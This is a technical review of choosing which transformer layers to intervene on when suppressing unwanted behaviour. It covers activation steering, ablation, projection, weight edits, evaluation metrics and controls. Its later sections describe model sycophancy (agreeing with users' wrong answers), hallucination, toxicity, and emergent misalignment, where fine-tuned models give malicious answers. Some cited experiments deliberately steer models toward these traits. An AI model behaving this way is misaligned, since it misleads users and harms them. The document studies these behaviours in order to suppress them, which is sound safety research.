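# Choosing which layers of a neural network to intervene on when suppressing unwanted behaviour

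## Layers, nodes and the ways of suppressing a behaviour

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. Training sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that govern those transformations, but it usually leaves some behaviour the developers do not want. A language model may produce insults, or repeat a false claim because the user seems to believe it. Developers can respond by training the whole network further. They can also use *suppression*, which here means making the behaviour rarer or weaker by changing the network's internal activity while it runs, or by changing a limited part of its weights.

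Most of these methods don't specify which layers to change, and the results depend heavily on that choice. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) tried one intervention at each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in turn. At early layers it had almost no effect, at layer 15 it moved the model in the desired direction, and at some other layers the model did worse than with no intervention. They wanted to strengthen a trait (conscientiousness) rather than suppress one, and much of the research on choosing layers has the same limitation.

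### A transformer as a running sum

Nearly all the evidence comes from language models built as transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through $L$ layers. In the notation of Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, layer $l$ updates it by

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{block}_l(h_{l-1}),$$

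where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $\mathrm{block}_l$ is whatever layer $l$ computes. After the last layer, an output step turns $h_L$ into a score for every possible next token. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps, which do not matter for the argument.)

The running vector $h$ is the *residual stream*. Layers add to it and never overwrite it, so the final state is a plain sum:

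$$h_L = h_0 + \mathrm{block}_1(h_0) + \dots + \mathrm{block}_L(h_{L-1}).$$

What layer 5 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 30, unless a layer in between adds its opposite. Each layer's contribution also depends on what the stream already holds, so a change at layer 5 alters what every later layer computes. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use *relative depth*, $l/L$, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 40 of 80 and layer 16 of 32 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

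Each block has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). The attention part consists of several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens into the current token's stream. The MLP works on one token at a time. If $x$ is the stream after attention has added its share, the MLP computes

$$s_l = \sigma(x W_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \text{output} = s_l W_{\mathrm{out}},$$

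with $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of $s_l$ is the activation of one *neuron*, or node: a single number that sets how much of that neuron's own output vector goes into the stream. Neurons are awkward units to work with, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing such components, attribute this to the way a network packs more features than it has neurons into nearly perpendicular directions of the same space.

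To find where a behaviour sits in a network, a researcher can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as toxicity, from the activations at one layer. A high probe score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network uses it. *Activation patching* tests whether the network uses it by copying an activation from one run of the model into another and recording how the output changes. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at a time. Each direction is called an *SAE feature*, and researchers hope that it represents a single concept. The dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the stream has coordinates.

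### The general form, and four operations

Let $S$ be the set of layers to change and $\alpha_l$ the strength of the change at layer $l$. A layer-restricted intervention puts a function $T_l$ after each chosen layer:

$$h_l = T_l\big(h_{l-1} + \mathrm{block}_l(h_{l-1});\ \alpha_l\big) \quad \text{for } l \in S,$$

and keeps the ordinary update everywhere else. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use nearly this form and let the strength vary from token to token as well. The members of $S$ are the *intervention layers*. A strength of zero means no change, so a full list of strengths would already determine $S$. It is still worth keeping the two apart, since many experiments fix the strength and vary only the layers.

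The first operation acts on neurons, inside the block. For each chosen neuron $j$ in a layer of $S$,

$$s_{l,j} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_l)\, s_{l,j} + \alpha_l\, \mu_{l,j}.$$

When $\alpha_l = 1$, this is *ablation*, and $\mu$ replaces the activation. The value of $\mu$ may be zero, the neuron's average, or its value on some other input. When $\mu = 0$ and $\alpha_l$ is between 0 and 1, it is *dampening*, which lets part of the signal through. Scoring neurons for this purpose is a separate problem. The unit of intervention can also be far smaller than a layer. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) applied the same weighted mix to the connections between heads and MLPs while searching for the ones to cut. They cut 12 of 11,611 connections in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. On the prompts that had drawn the most toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567.

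The second operation subtracts a *steering vector*. Its usual recipe is a difference of averages,

$$v_l = \text{mean of } h_l \text{ with the behaviour} - \text{mean of } h_l \text{ without it},$$

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l - \alpha_l v_l \quad \text{for } l \in S.$$

Experiments that strengthen a trait use the same formula with a plus sign.

Projection, the third, removes whatever the stream holds along a direction. With $\hat v$ the direction scaled to length 1,

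$$h_l \leftarrow h_l - \alpha_l (h_l \cdot \hat v)\, \hat v \quad \text{for } l \in S,$$

and $\alpha_l = 1$ deletes the component entirely. Subtraction moves every input by the same distance; projection takes away only what is there. Suppose one input has a component of 2 along $\hat v$ and another has 0. Subtracting $2\hat v$ brings the first to 0 and pushes the second to −2, past neutral, while projection leaves both at 0.

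In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested both operations on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model that tended to answer certain mildly uncomfortable requests with clarifying questions. Jalal-Kamali computed a direction at layer 40 from 50 requests and tested it on another 50. Subtraction at layer 40 alone ($S = \{40\}$) cut the rate of this behaviour from 40 per cent to 16, 4 and 0 per cent at strengths of 3, 6 and 12. The median length of the stream at that layer was 12.1, so the strongest push was about as large as the stream itself. Projection at all 80 layers cut the behaviour from 21 of 50 requests to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two sets of requests were swapped. Projecting out a random direction left 19 and 23. Subtraction may have reached zero because it overshot. A strong enough push drives the model towards the opposite response, which projection cannot do.

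The fourth operation changes weights:

$$W_l \leftarrow W_l + \alpha_l\,(M_l \odot \Delta W_l) \quad \text{for } l \in S,$$

where $\Delta W_l$ is an update, $M_l$ is a mask of zeros and ones that picks out the weights allowed to move, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training usually finds the update by balancing two goals, the new behaviour on a *forget set* (examples the model should stop handling) and the old behaviour on a *retain set* (examples it should still handle). The line between this and the other operations is thinner than it looks. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, dampen neurons before the nonlinear function, where a layer's output is $Wx + b$. Multiplying one neuron's row of $W$ and its entry of $b$ by the dampening factor has exactly the same effect, permanently and with no extra work when the model runs.

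### Why anyone restricts the set of layers

The main reason not to intervene at every layer is the risk of *side effects*, which are unwanted changes to fluency, knowledge, skills or other behaviours. Suau and colleagues found such effects in MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, when they set toxicity-related neurons to zero. Zeroing a small number reduced toxic output, but zeroing more than about 2,000 raised toxicity again and also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Halving the activations instead let them treat around 4,000 neurons with perplexity largely unchanged. Dampening random neurons worsened perplexity and barely changed toxicity. Haider and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, make the general point that many neurons carry little or no information about the behaviour, so shifting them only disturbs the representation. The same ought to hold for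 whole layers.

Intervening on more layers at full strength can do harm. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models towards answers that fit a given personality trait, so this experiment also strengthened a behaviour rather than suppressing one. They counted 942 severe failures of fluency, 915 of which came from a single trait on a single model. In that setting, the count rose from 30 with three layers to 261 with four and 624 with five. Much of the harm came from the total strength of the intervention across layers. When they divided the strength by the square root of the number of layers, the average perplexity increase on the Llama model fell from about 143 to about 3 for one selection method that used four layers.

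Suppressing a trait may do less damage than amplifying it, and the damage per layer is not fixed. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that pushing too hard against a trait makes text less coherent, but that coherence falls sooner and more steeply when the push is towards an extreme version of the trait. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), strong suppression across several layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.2 to 64.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 82.4 to 80.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

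A second reason is the computation required, mostly to search for the best set of layers. Adding a vector to the stream takes almost no computing time, but a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers and more than four billion possible sets in all, and an exhaustive comparison would have to test each one. Researchers also normally train a separate SAE for each layer, which takes a lot of computation in large models, and *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) could use SAEs for only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

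Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original's prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was deleted, which was catastrophic. Deleting a middle layer did little harm. From this and other measurements they proposed four overlapping stages. The earliest layers assemble tokens into words and names, and the next group builds up features of meaning. After roughly the halfway point, layers turn those features into candidate next tokens, and the last ones sharpen the choice. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, add that the leading candidates at early layers are mostly common tokens, statistical guesses that later layers refine.

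This picture is the usual argument for intervening in the middle layers, since the behaviour may not have formed in the early layers and the output is nearly settled by the late ones. It is only a reasonable first guess. Billa tried to redirect answers from "London" to "Paris" in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, and found that intervening at the middle layer had no effect in either, while a later layer worked in both (layer 22 in Gemma, layer 13 in OLMo). In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), skipping middle layers changed the later layers' updates more than skipping outer layers did, which complicates the idea that middle layers are the safe ones to disturb. This need not contradict Lad and colleagues, who looked at final predictions on ordinary text, because a model may reach the same next token through different intermediate updates.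 But whether the middle layers count as "robust" depends on what one measures. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise found, after pruning layers across many tasks, that shallow layers mattered most for likelihood and retrieval and deeper ones for reasoning and generation, though the pattern varied with the task, the metric and the model.

Some apparent specialisation is an artefact of the test material. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of early-layer and late-layer damage on mathematics solutions and encyclopedia text. In five models, early damage seemed to affect one kind of text more than the other. In the three models with a full breakdown, this effect came from whitespace, which is far more common in mathematics solutions, and it reversed when whitespace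 was excluded.

### Measuring at one layer, acting at another

Researchers can measure a direction at one layer and intervene at others. Jalal-Kamali measured at layer 40 and projected at all 80 layers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, which studied how models correct themselves under steering, used an SAE trained on layer 50 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but applied its features at layer 33, where the results were better. Others, including Billa, compute a separate direction at each layer and apply it there.

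A toy model with two blocks shows why it matters where we intervene. The stream has two coordinates and starts at (1, 0), and the second coordinate carries the unwanted behaviour. Block 1 adds (0, 2). Block 2 adds 3 to the second coordinate and adds half of the second coordinate's incoming value to the first. "Removal" means setting the second coordinate to zero.

| Removal | Stream entering block 2 | Final stream |
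|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (2, 5) |
| After block 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| After block 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
| After both | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Removal after block 1 keeps the behaviour out of the first coordinate, but block 2 then writes it again, leaving a 3 in the second coordinate of the final stream. Removal after block 2 clears the second coordinate, but block 2 has already copied half of the earlier signal into the first, which ends at 2 instead of 1. An output step that used only the second coordinate would be unaffected by this trace, but one that also used the first would still respond to it. Only removal at both points eliminates the behaviour entirely, and that requires a second intervention.

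Jalal-Kamali projected out the component at every layer because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one. In the toy model, block 2 adds its 3 regardless of its input. Real components may also change their contribution in response to the removal, which is called self-repair.

The example also shows that a vector can have the right direction but the wrong strength. Suppose a researcher measures the behaviour after block 1, finds the vector (0, 2), and subtracts it there. The result is (1, 3), the same as for projection. If the researcher subtracts the same vector after block 2 instead, the final stream is (2, 3). The direction is still right, but the behaviour has grown to 5, so subtracting 2 is not enough. Removing it fully at that point would take a strength of 2.5, meaning 2.5 times the vector.

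## Deciding what to measure before comparing layers

The best layer for suppressing a behaviour can depend on how you measure the behaviour, which side effects you count, and how strongly you intervene at each layer. For example, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in one model, ablating one layer at a time pointed to layers 13 to 15 as the main source of the next repeated token, but intervening there was not the best way to keep whole responses out of loops.

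### What counts as removing a behaviour

In their 2023 work on GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues treat a behaviour as a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of text that the model $M$ predicts well. Its loss $\mathcal{L}(M,\mathcal{D})$, the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next, is below some threshold $K$. Removing the behaviour means producing a changed model $M^*$ with

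$$\mathcal{L}(M^*,\mathcal{D}) > K \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{L}(M^*,\mathcal{D}') \le \mathcal{L}(M,\mathcal{D}')$$

for every $\mathcal{D}'$ that has no text in common with $\mathcal{D}$. So the loss must be high on the target and no worse on anything unrelated. They call these two goals efficacy and specificity.

Nobody can test every unrelated behaviour, so measuring specificity means choosing a few tests, and the choice matters. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model against toxic text, its loss on ordinary web text stayed at about 4.2, so this test alone would have revealed no damage. But on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage, the loss rose from 4.6 to 7.4.

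Loss on the target text can also be a poor measure of efficacy. Cutting 84 connections lowered the average toxicity score of the model's own completions from about 0.45 to 0.28, but its loss on toxic text barely changed (4.95 before, 4.90 after). A model can therefore write fewer insults without getting worse at predicting them. For most purposes the completions matter more, so it makes sense to keep the definition's two parts but replace the loss on the target with a more direct measure of the behaviour.

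### What each measurement can miss

The cheapest measure uses questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The researcher compares the model's raw scores (logits) for the two answers,

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-),$$

with and without the intervention. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this is practical at every layer. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used it on 36 datasets while strengthening behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average shift was in the intended direction, but about a third of individual samples moved the other way, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. An average alone would hide this.

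Answer probabilities may also fail to predict what the model writes. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours. He chose the layers and strengths using two-answer questions, then had a language model score free text for three of the behaviours on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35, but steering against hallucination raised its score from 1.86 to about 2.08, and so did steering towards it. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried to predict which individual examples would respond to steering. Their method worked on some multiple-choice datasets but was inconsistent in free text.

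Scoring free text requires a judge, which can make mistakes. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, labelled 120 responses by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 85 per cent of them for fabrication and 82 per cent for omission. In *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), the automatic judge failed its calibration test, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.562. The choice of classifier can also change the result. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) compared steering at one layer with steering at every layer, at equal toxicity. On a Granite model, steering at one layer produced more fluent text than most of the every-layer settings when toxicity was measured with one classifier, but there was no significant difference with another.

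Researchers usually report perplexity as a measure of fluency, but the term can refer to two measurements. One is the altered model's perplexity on text written by people. In *One Vector or Many?*, steering every layer of Gemma-2-2B raised this by 24 to 26 per cent on online comments, while earlier work reported increases of 1.5 to 7.2 per cent on Wikipedia text, so the choice of text may affect the result a great deal. The other is the original model's perplexity on the altered model's output. A very low value on this measure is also a bad sign, because text that repeats in a loop is easy to predict. *CircuitSteer* therefore accepts results only if normalised perplexity is between 0.01 and 1.5.

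General tests such as MMLU can miss a collapse in the writing. In *Steering at the Source*, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for five of six traits, even at strengths where the text had stopped making sense. However, *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found catastrophic losses on MMLU when models were steered towards emotional and creative styles, though much smaller ones for styles like "concise". Limiting the damage on some tests also doesn't ensure that skills they don't cover are preserved. Raj limited the damage on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge for science and HellaSwag for common sense), but accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems still fell by an average of 10 points.

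*KL divergence* measures disturbance without a judge or an answer key. If $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the intervention,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

which is zero when nothing has changed. Luo and colleagues average it over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. Its weakness is that it counts harmless changes too. A model that merely switched to synonyms would score badly, and one that lost a skill the prompts never call on would score well.

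At a minimum, I would measure the behaviour by judging the model's free-text responses, and the side effects with a coherence score, one general test and KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

### Putting strengths on one scale

The length of the stream's activations varies with depth, so a sweep that subtracts a vector of the same length at every layer makes a larger relative change at some layers than at others. For example, a vector of length 10 is 50 per cent of an activation of length 20 at an early layer, but only 10 per cent of an activation of length 100 at a late one.

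The usual correction sets the strength as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses this rule for adding a vector, and for suppression the sign changes:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l - c\,\|h_l\|\,\hat v_l.$$

With $c = 0.1$, the push has length 2 at the early layer and 10 at the late one. Raj instead divides the length of the push by the average length of unsteered activations at the layer where it is applied, which gives nearly the same number without rescaling at every token.

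Measuring intervention strength in raw units can create misleading differences between layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) amplified refusal-related SAE features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using one fixed list of strengths. Under 3 per cent of the features failed to reach the required effect at layer 20, compared with 46 per cent at layer 36. Layer 36 may be a poor place to intervene, or the list may not have gone high enough for it. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that a raw push ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the residual stream's length across models of different sizes. Their experiments, which also added concepts rather than suppressing them, initially seemed to show that larger models responded more strongly. The trend disappeared when they corrected the units, the measure of success, or the use of one fixed layer and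 strength.

A relative scale still leaves open how large $c$ should be. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the stream's length was about 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24, while the average difference between emotional and neutral examples had a length of only 33 to 59. Setting $c = 1$ would have made the push about seven times as long as that difference. *FearCaut-Qwen* therefore measures strength in multiples of the difference. For suppression, it helps to report this multiple alongside $c$, because a push much longer than the difference is likely to overshoot neutral.

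Equal length does not guarantee equal disturbance either. For a small push $cv$, Luo and colleagues give the approximation

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a push in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of $v^\top F v$, so Luo and colleagues adjust $c$ until the KL divergence on neutral prompts matches.

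### Comparing layers within a limit on side effects

Since each layer may need a different strength, the fairest comparison is between the strongest suppression each can achieve without doing too much damage. Let $E_l(\alpha)$ be the suppression at layer $l$ and strength $\alpha$, and let $D_{l,k}(\alpha)$ be the damage on test $k$. The best layer is then

$$l^* = \arg\max_l\ \max_{\alpha}\ E_l(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to } D_{l,k}(\alpha) \le \varepsilon_k \text{ for every } k.$$

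Suppose a model shows a behaviour on 40 per cent of prompts, and a sweep of two layers gives these invented results:

| Relative strength | Layer 10: behaviour | Layer 10: MMLU loss | Layer 20: behaviour | Layer 20: MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.5 points | 20% | 2 points |
| 0.2 | 18% | 2 points | 8% | 7 points |
| 0.3 | 10% | 6 points | 2% | 20 points |

Layer 20 suppresses the behaviour more than layer 10 at every intervention strength. But if the intervention may lower the MMLU score by at most 3 points, layer 10 reduces the behaviour to 18 per cent and layer 20 reduces it to 20 per cent. With a limit of 7 points, layer 20 does better, reducing it to 8 per cent compared with 10 per cent for layer 10. The researcher has to set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one that favours the layer they prefer.

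Raj applied limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and allowed for measurement error by requiring the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval to stay within the limit on all three protected tests. The procedure could always leave the model unchanged, and under the 1-point limit it did so in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. However, Raj chose the layer based on the behaviour alone and applied the limit only when choosing the strength, so the procedure could miss a layer with slightly less effect and much less damage.

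A single cut-off can be arbitrary, so *Steering at the Source* averages the best trait control available at each coherence level from 80 out of 100 upwards. Comparing whole curves of intended effect against side effects is better still, since a method or layer can look better simply because someone tested it at a stronger setting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 15 measures to test 23 methods of making models express a concept, and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect.

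### Three controls

The first control to run is a random direction of the same magnitude at the same layer. This control matters especially for suppression, because almost any damage can stop a model from doing something. Luikham subtracted deception directions at layers 19 to 32 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 86 to 97 per cent of the responses that had contained fabrications became honest. Subtracting random directions did the same for 35 per cent. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), random SAE features, matched by number and layer, suppressed the original answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time in most subject areas, but almost never produced the intended replacement.

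Random directions had almost no average effect in Raj's two-answer tests. This is expected, since a random push is as likely to favour one answer as the other, but in free text a confused response may count as a suppressed one. Random directions are also a limited control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to the real direction, so beating them shows only that the direction matters. Luo and colleagues also built vectors from the real examples with the labels randomly swapped. A quarter of these had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the real vector's average effect did not clearly beat that of the swapped-label vectors at the strict threshold set in advance.

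To test whether the layers were well chosen, researchers need to apply the real intervention at randomly chosen layers, because comparing it with a random direction doesn't test the choice of layer. Both sets need the same number of layers, the same limit on side effects and equally careful tuning of the intervention's strength. If the random layers do equally well, the selection method has added nothing, even if the intervention itself works.

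The remaining control is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its performance on another. Otherwise the winner will look better than it is. Writing $\hat E_l$ for the measured suppression and $E_l$ for the true value, and assuming each measurement is right on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_l \hat E_l\big] \ge \max_l E_l.$$

The layer with the best measured score tends to owe part of that score to luck. Suppose that intervening at any of 32 layers leaves the behaviour present on exactly 20 per cent of prompts, and a researcher tests each layer on a separate set of 50 prompts. The lowest of the 32 measured rates will be about 9 per cent on average, although no layer is better than any other. Testing every layer on the same prompts usually reduces this bias, because the errors are then correlated, but doesn't remove it. Testing several intervention strengths at each layer increases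 it.

Brain researchers have the same problem when they pick out active regions and test them on the same scans, which *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* describes as a circular error, or "double dipping". In language models, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons that best distinguished a concept had a separation score of about 6 on the data used to select them but about 2 on new data. Hundia and colleagues avoid the problem by building vectors on 300 examples, choosing among 22 layers and five strengths on another 50, and reporting results on a final 50.

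Side effects also need to be measured on separate data. Raj's average behavioural gain was almost identical on the selection data (0.125) and on new data (0.124), so it showed little sign of bias. But of the 24 settings that changed the model under the 1-point limit, only 9 kept both their effect and their protected test scores on new data, compared with 40 of 55 under the 3-point limit. Raj notes that wide confidence intervals may explain some of the failures at the strictest limit.

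### Adding a trait and removing it

In experiments on adding personality traits, *PERSONA* (2026) compared five layers of Qwen2.5-7B at one fixed strength and chose layer 20 because it produced the most trait expression. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) likewise defines the best layer as the one with the largest increase. Layers chosen this way may not be the best for removing a trait. Adding a trait requires supplying the right information in a form that later layers can use, whereas removing one only requires disrupting something the behaviour depends on, which may be possible in many more places.

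Few direct tests exist. *Steering at the Source* tested both adding and removing traits, although it compared places to intervene within the network's blocks instead of sweeping every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, acting on three attention heads worked best for removing all three safety-related traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), but the residual stream after attention worked better for adding them. The heads were best for both adding and removing the other three traits, and for nearly everything in Qwen2.5-7B.

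*RAPTOR* (2026) compared the strength needed at each layer to move a model towards or away from a concept. The most extreme strengths were needed to move it away, and late layers were more likely to need an unusually strong push. *Steering by Influence* (2026) found that leaving out the first and last layers mostly prevented a Llama model from expressing an added concept, while a Gemma model still performed well. Perplexity stayed much steadier when suppressing concepts than when adding them, which suggests that suppression and addition may also need different limits on strength.

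Raj measured the gain from adding a trait and from removing it at nine candidate layers, then chose the layer with the largest sum of the two. A layer that is excellent for adding the trait could therefore be chosen even if it is mediocre for removing it. A better way to choose a layer for suppression is to repeat the sweep with the sign reversed and rank the layers on that result alone.

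## Where in the network particular behaviours have been found

Every layer sweep needs a range to search, and the easiest way to choose one is to look up where other researchers intervened on the same behaviour. The strength of the evidence for those published layers varies a lot. Some come from experiments that changed each layer in turn and recorded what the model did. Others come from probes, and quite a few were chosen only because an earlier paper used them or because no other layer had an SAE.

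### Malicious persona, sycophancy and hallucination

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered three models towards a malicious persona (which they label "evil"), sycophancy and hallucination. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, they intervened at layer 16 for all three traits. In Qwen2.5-7B, they used layer 20 for the malicious persona and sycophancy, and layer 16 for hallucination. These layers are at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.71. All the experiments strengthened the traits.

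The layers for the two larger models came from *Persona Vectors* (2025), where Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that steering worked best at those layers. They did not test the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and Heyman and Vandeputte do not report searching for its best layer, so the choice of layer 16 for that model is closer to a convention than an experimental finding.

Heyman and Vandeputte found a possible reason why these layers work. They took responses written under an instruction to show a trait, ran them through the model with and without that instruction, and computed the difference in activations and how much each layer added to it. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the steering layer was either the last one to make a large contribution or the one right after it. The accumulated difference began to level off at about the same depth, so the model seems to have mostly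 finished writing the trait into the residual stream by then. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test suppression, but if that is right, the same layers should suit it too, since an earlier subtraction would leave the later contributions in place, as in the toy model with two blocks.

One layer also doesn't capture the whole trait. Jointly training a vector for every layer raised the average trait score at a fixed level of coherence from 89.0 to 98.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.6 to 96.1 in Qwen2.5-7B.

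Activation patching provides more direct evidence of where sycophancy arises. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice questions while a "jury" of other agents pressed it towards a wrong answer. Copying in activations from runs without this pressure had no effect at layers 10 to 12. It began to restore the original answer at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards it closed 96.8 per cent of the gap between the pressured and unpressured runs. Mistral-7B showed the effect in the same range of layers.

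Layers 14 to 18 probably transfer the jury's opinion to the position where the model forms its answer. A patch before layer 14 fails because those layers transfer the opinion again, while a patch after layer 18 comes once the transfer is complete. This explanation fits the finding that attention carried the effect and the MLPs made no detectable contribution. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) likewise reports that earlier research located sycophancy in a few middle-layer attention heads, although steering there had only weak effects.

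A patch at almost any late layer will therefore work, which makes late patches poor evidence of where a behaviour is located. This problem affects *When Truth Is Overridden*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to MMLU questions, always with a wrong answer. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Patching Llama-3.1-8B at layer 32 of 32 and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 27 of 28 reduced sycophancy, but replacing the residual stream after the last layer is nearly the same as replacing the answer. They chose these layers because the difference between runs with and without the opinion peaked there, yet elsewhere in the paper they put Llama's peak at about layer 23.

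Their other measurement, the *logit lens*, is more useful. It applies the model's output step to the stream at each layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama, the preference shifted towards the user's answer around layers 16 to 19. This agrees well with the patching window and with the steering layer from *Persona Vectors*, so the location of sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B is probably the best supported in this literature.

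*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses the same layer numbers in every model. It computes a sycophancy vector at layer 20 and applies it at layers 19 to 21, either to strengthen the behaviour or to suppress it. Layer 20 has a relative depth of 0.71 in a 28-layer model and 0.63 in a 32-layer one, so using a fixed layer number doesn't keep the relative depth constant.

### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow training. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal cause in GPT-4o. They trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much fine-tuning on bad data had increased their activation. They then steered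 the original model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, at strengths that left no more than 10 per cent of responses incoherent. These results give little evidence about which layers work best, because the SAE covered only the middle layer.

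Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2025), among others, for the idea that a few directions can account for such broad changes in behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea with a stronger test. The researchers projected a small set of directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, and broad misalignment did not develop. When they projected out a random set of the same size at the same layers, 27.5 per cent of responses were misaligned, almost exactly the rate without intervention. Random-direction controls like this one test the choice of directions but not the choice of layers.

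*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) compared layers for each model and each domain of training data. The researchers shortlisted the layers whose activations best separated aligned from misaligned responses, steered the model towards misalignment at each one, and kept the layer where steering was most successful. The directions found for different domains had little in common at any layer.

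That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o results, where the same features worked across several misaligned models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were the same in every fine-tuned model, although a head in the same place need not have the same function. The training data may explain the disagreement, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used deliberately bad advice and code, whereas the context-confusion study concerned data that looks harmless. For now, it would be unwise to reuse a choice of layer from one misaligned model in another without testing it again.

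### Toxicity and harmful requests

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the earlier layer-by-layer tests of suppressing toxicity in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*. They had a model continue a prompt several times and judge which continuations were toxic. They then placed toxic and non-toxic continuations in front of the original prompt, computed the difference in the attention outputs, and subtracted it as the model generated text. On one test set, this reduced Llama-2-7B's share of toxic responses from 71.2 to 31.0 per cent, but perplexity rose from 8.3 to 25.8.

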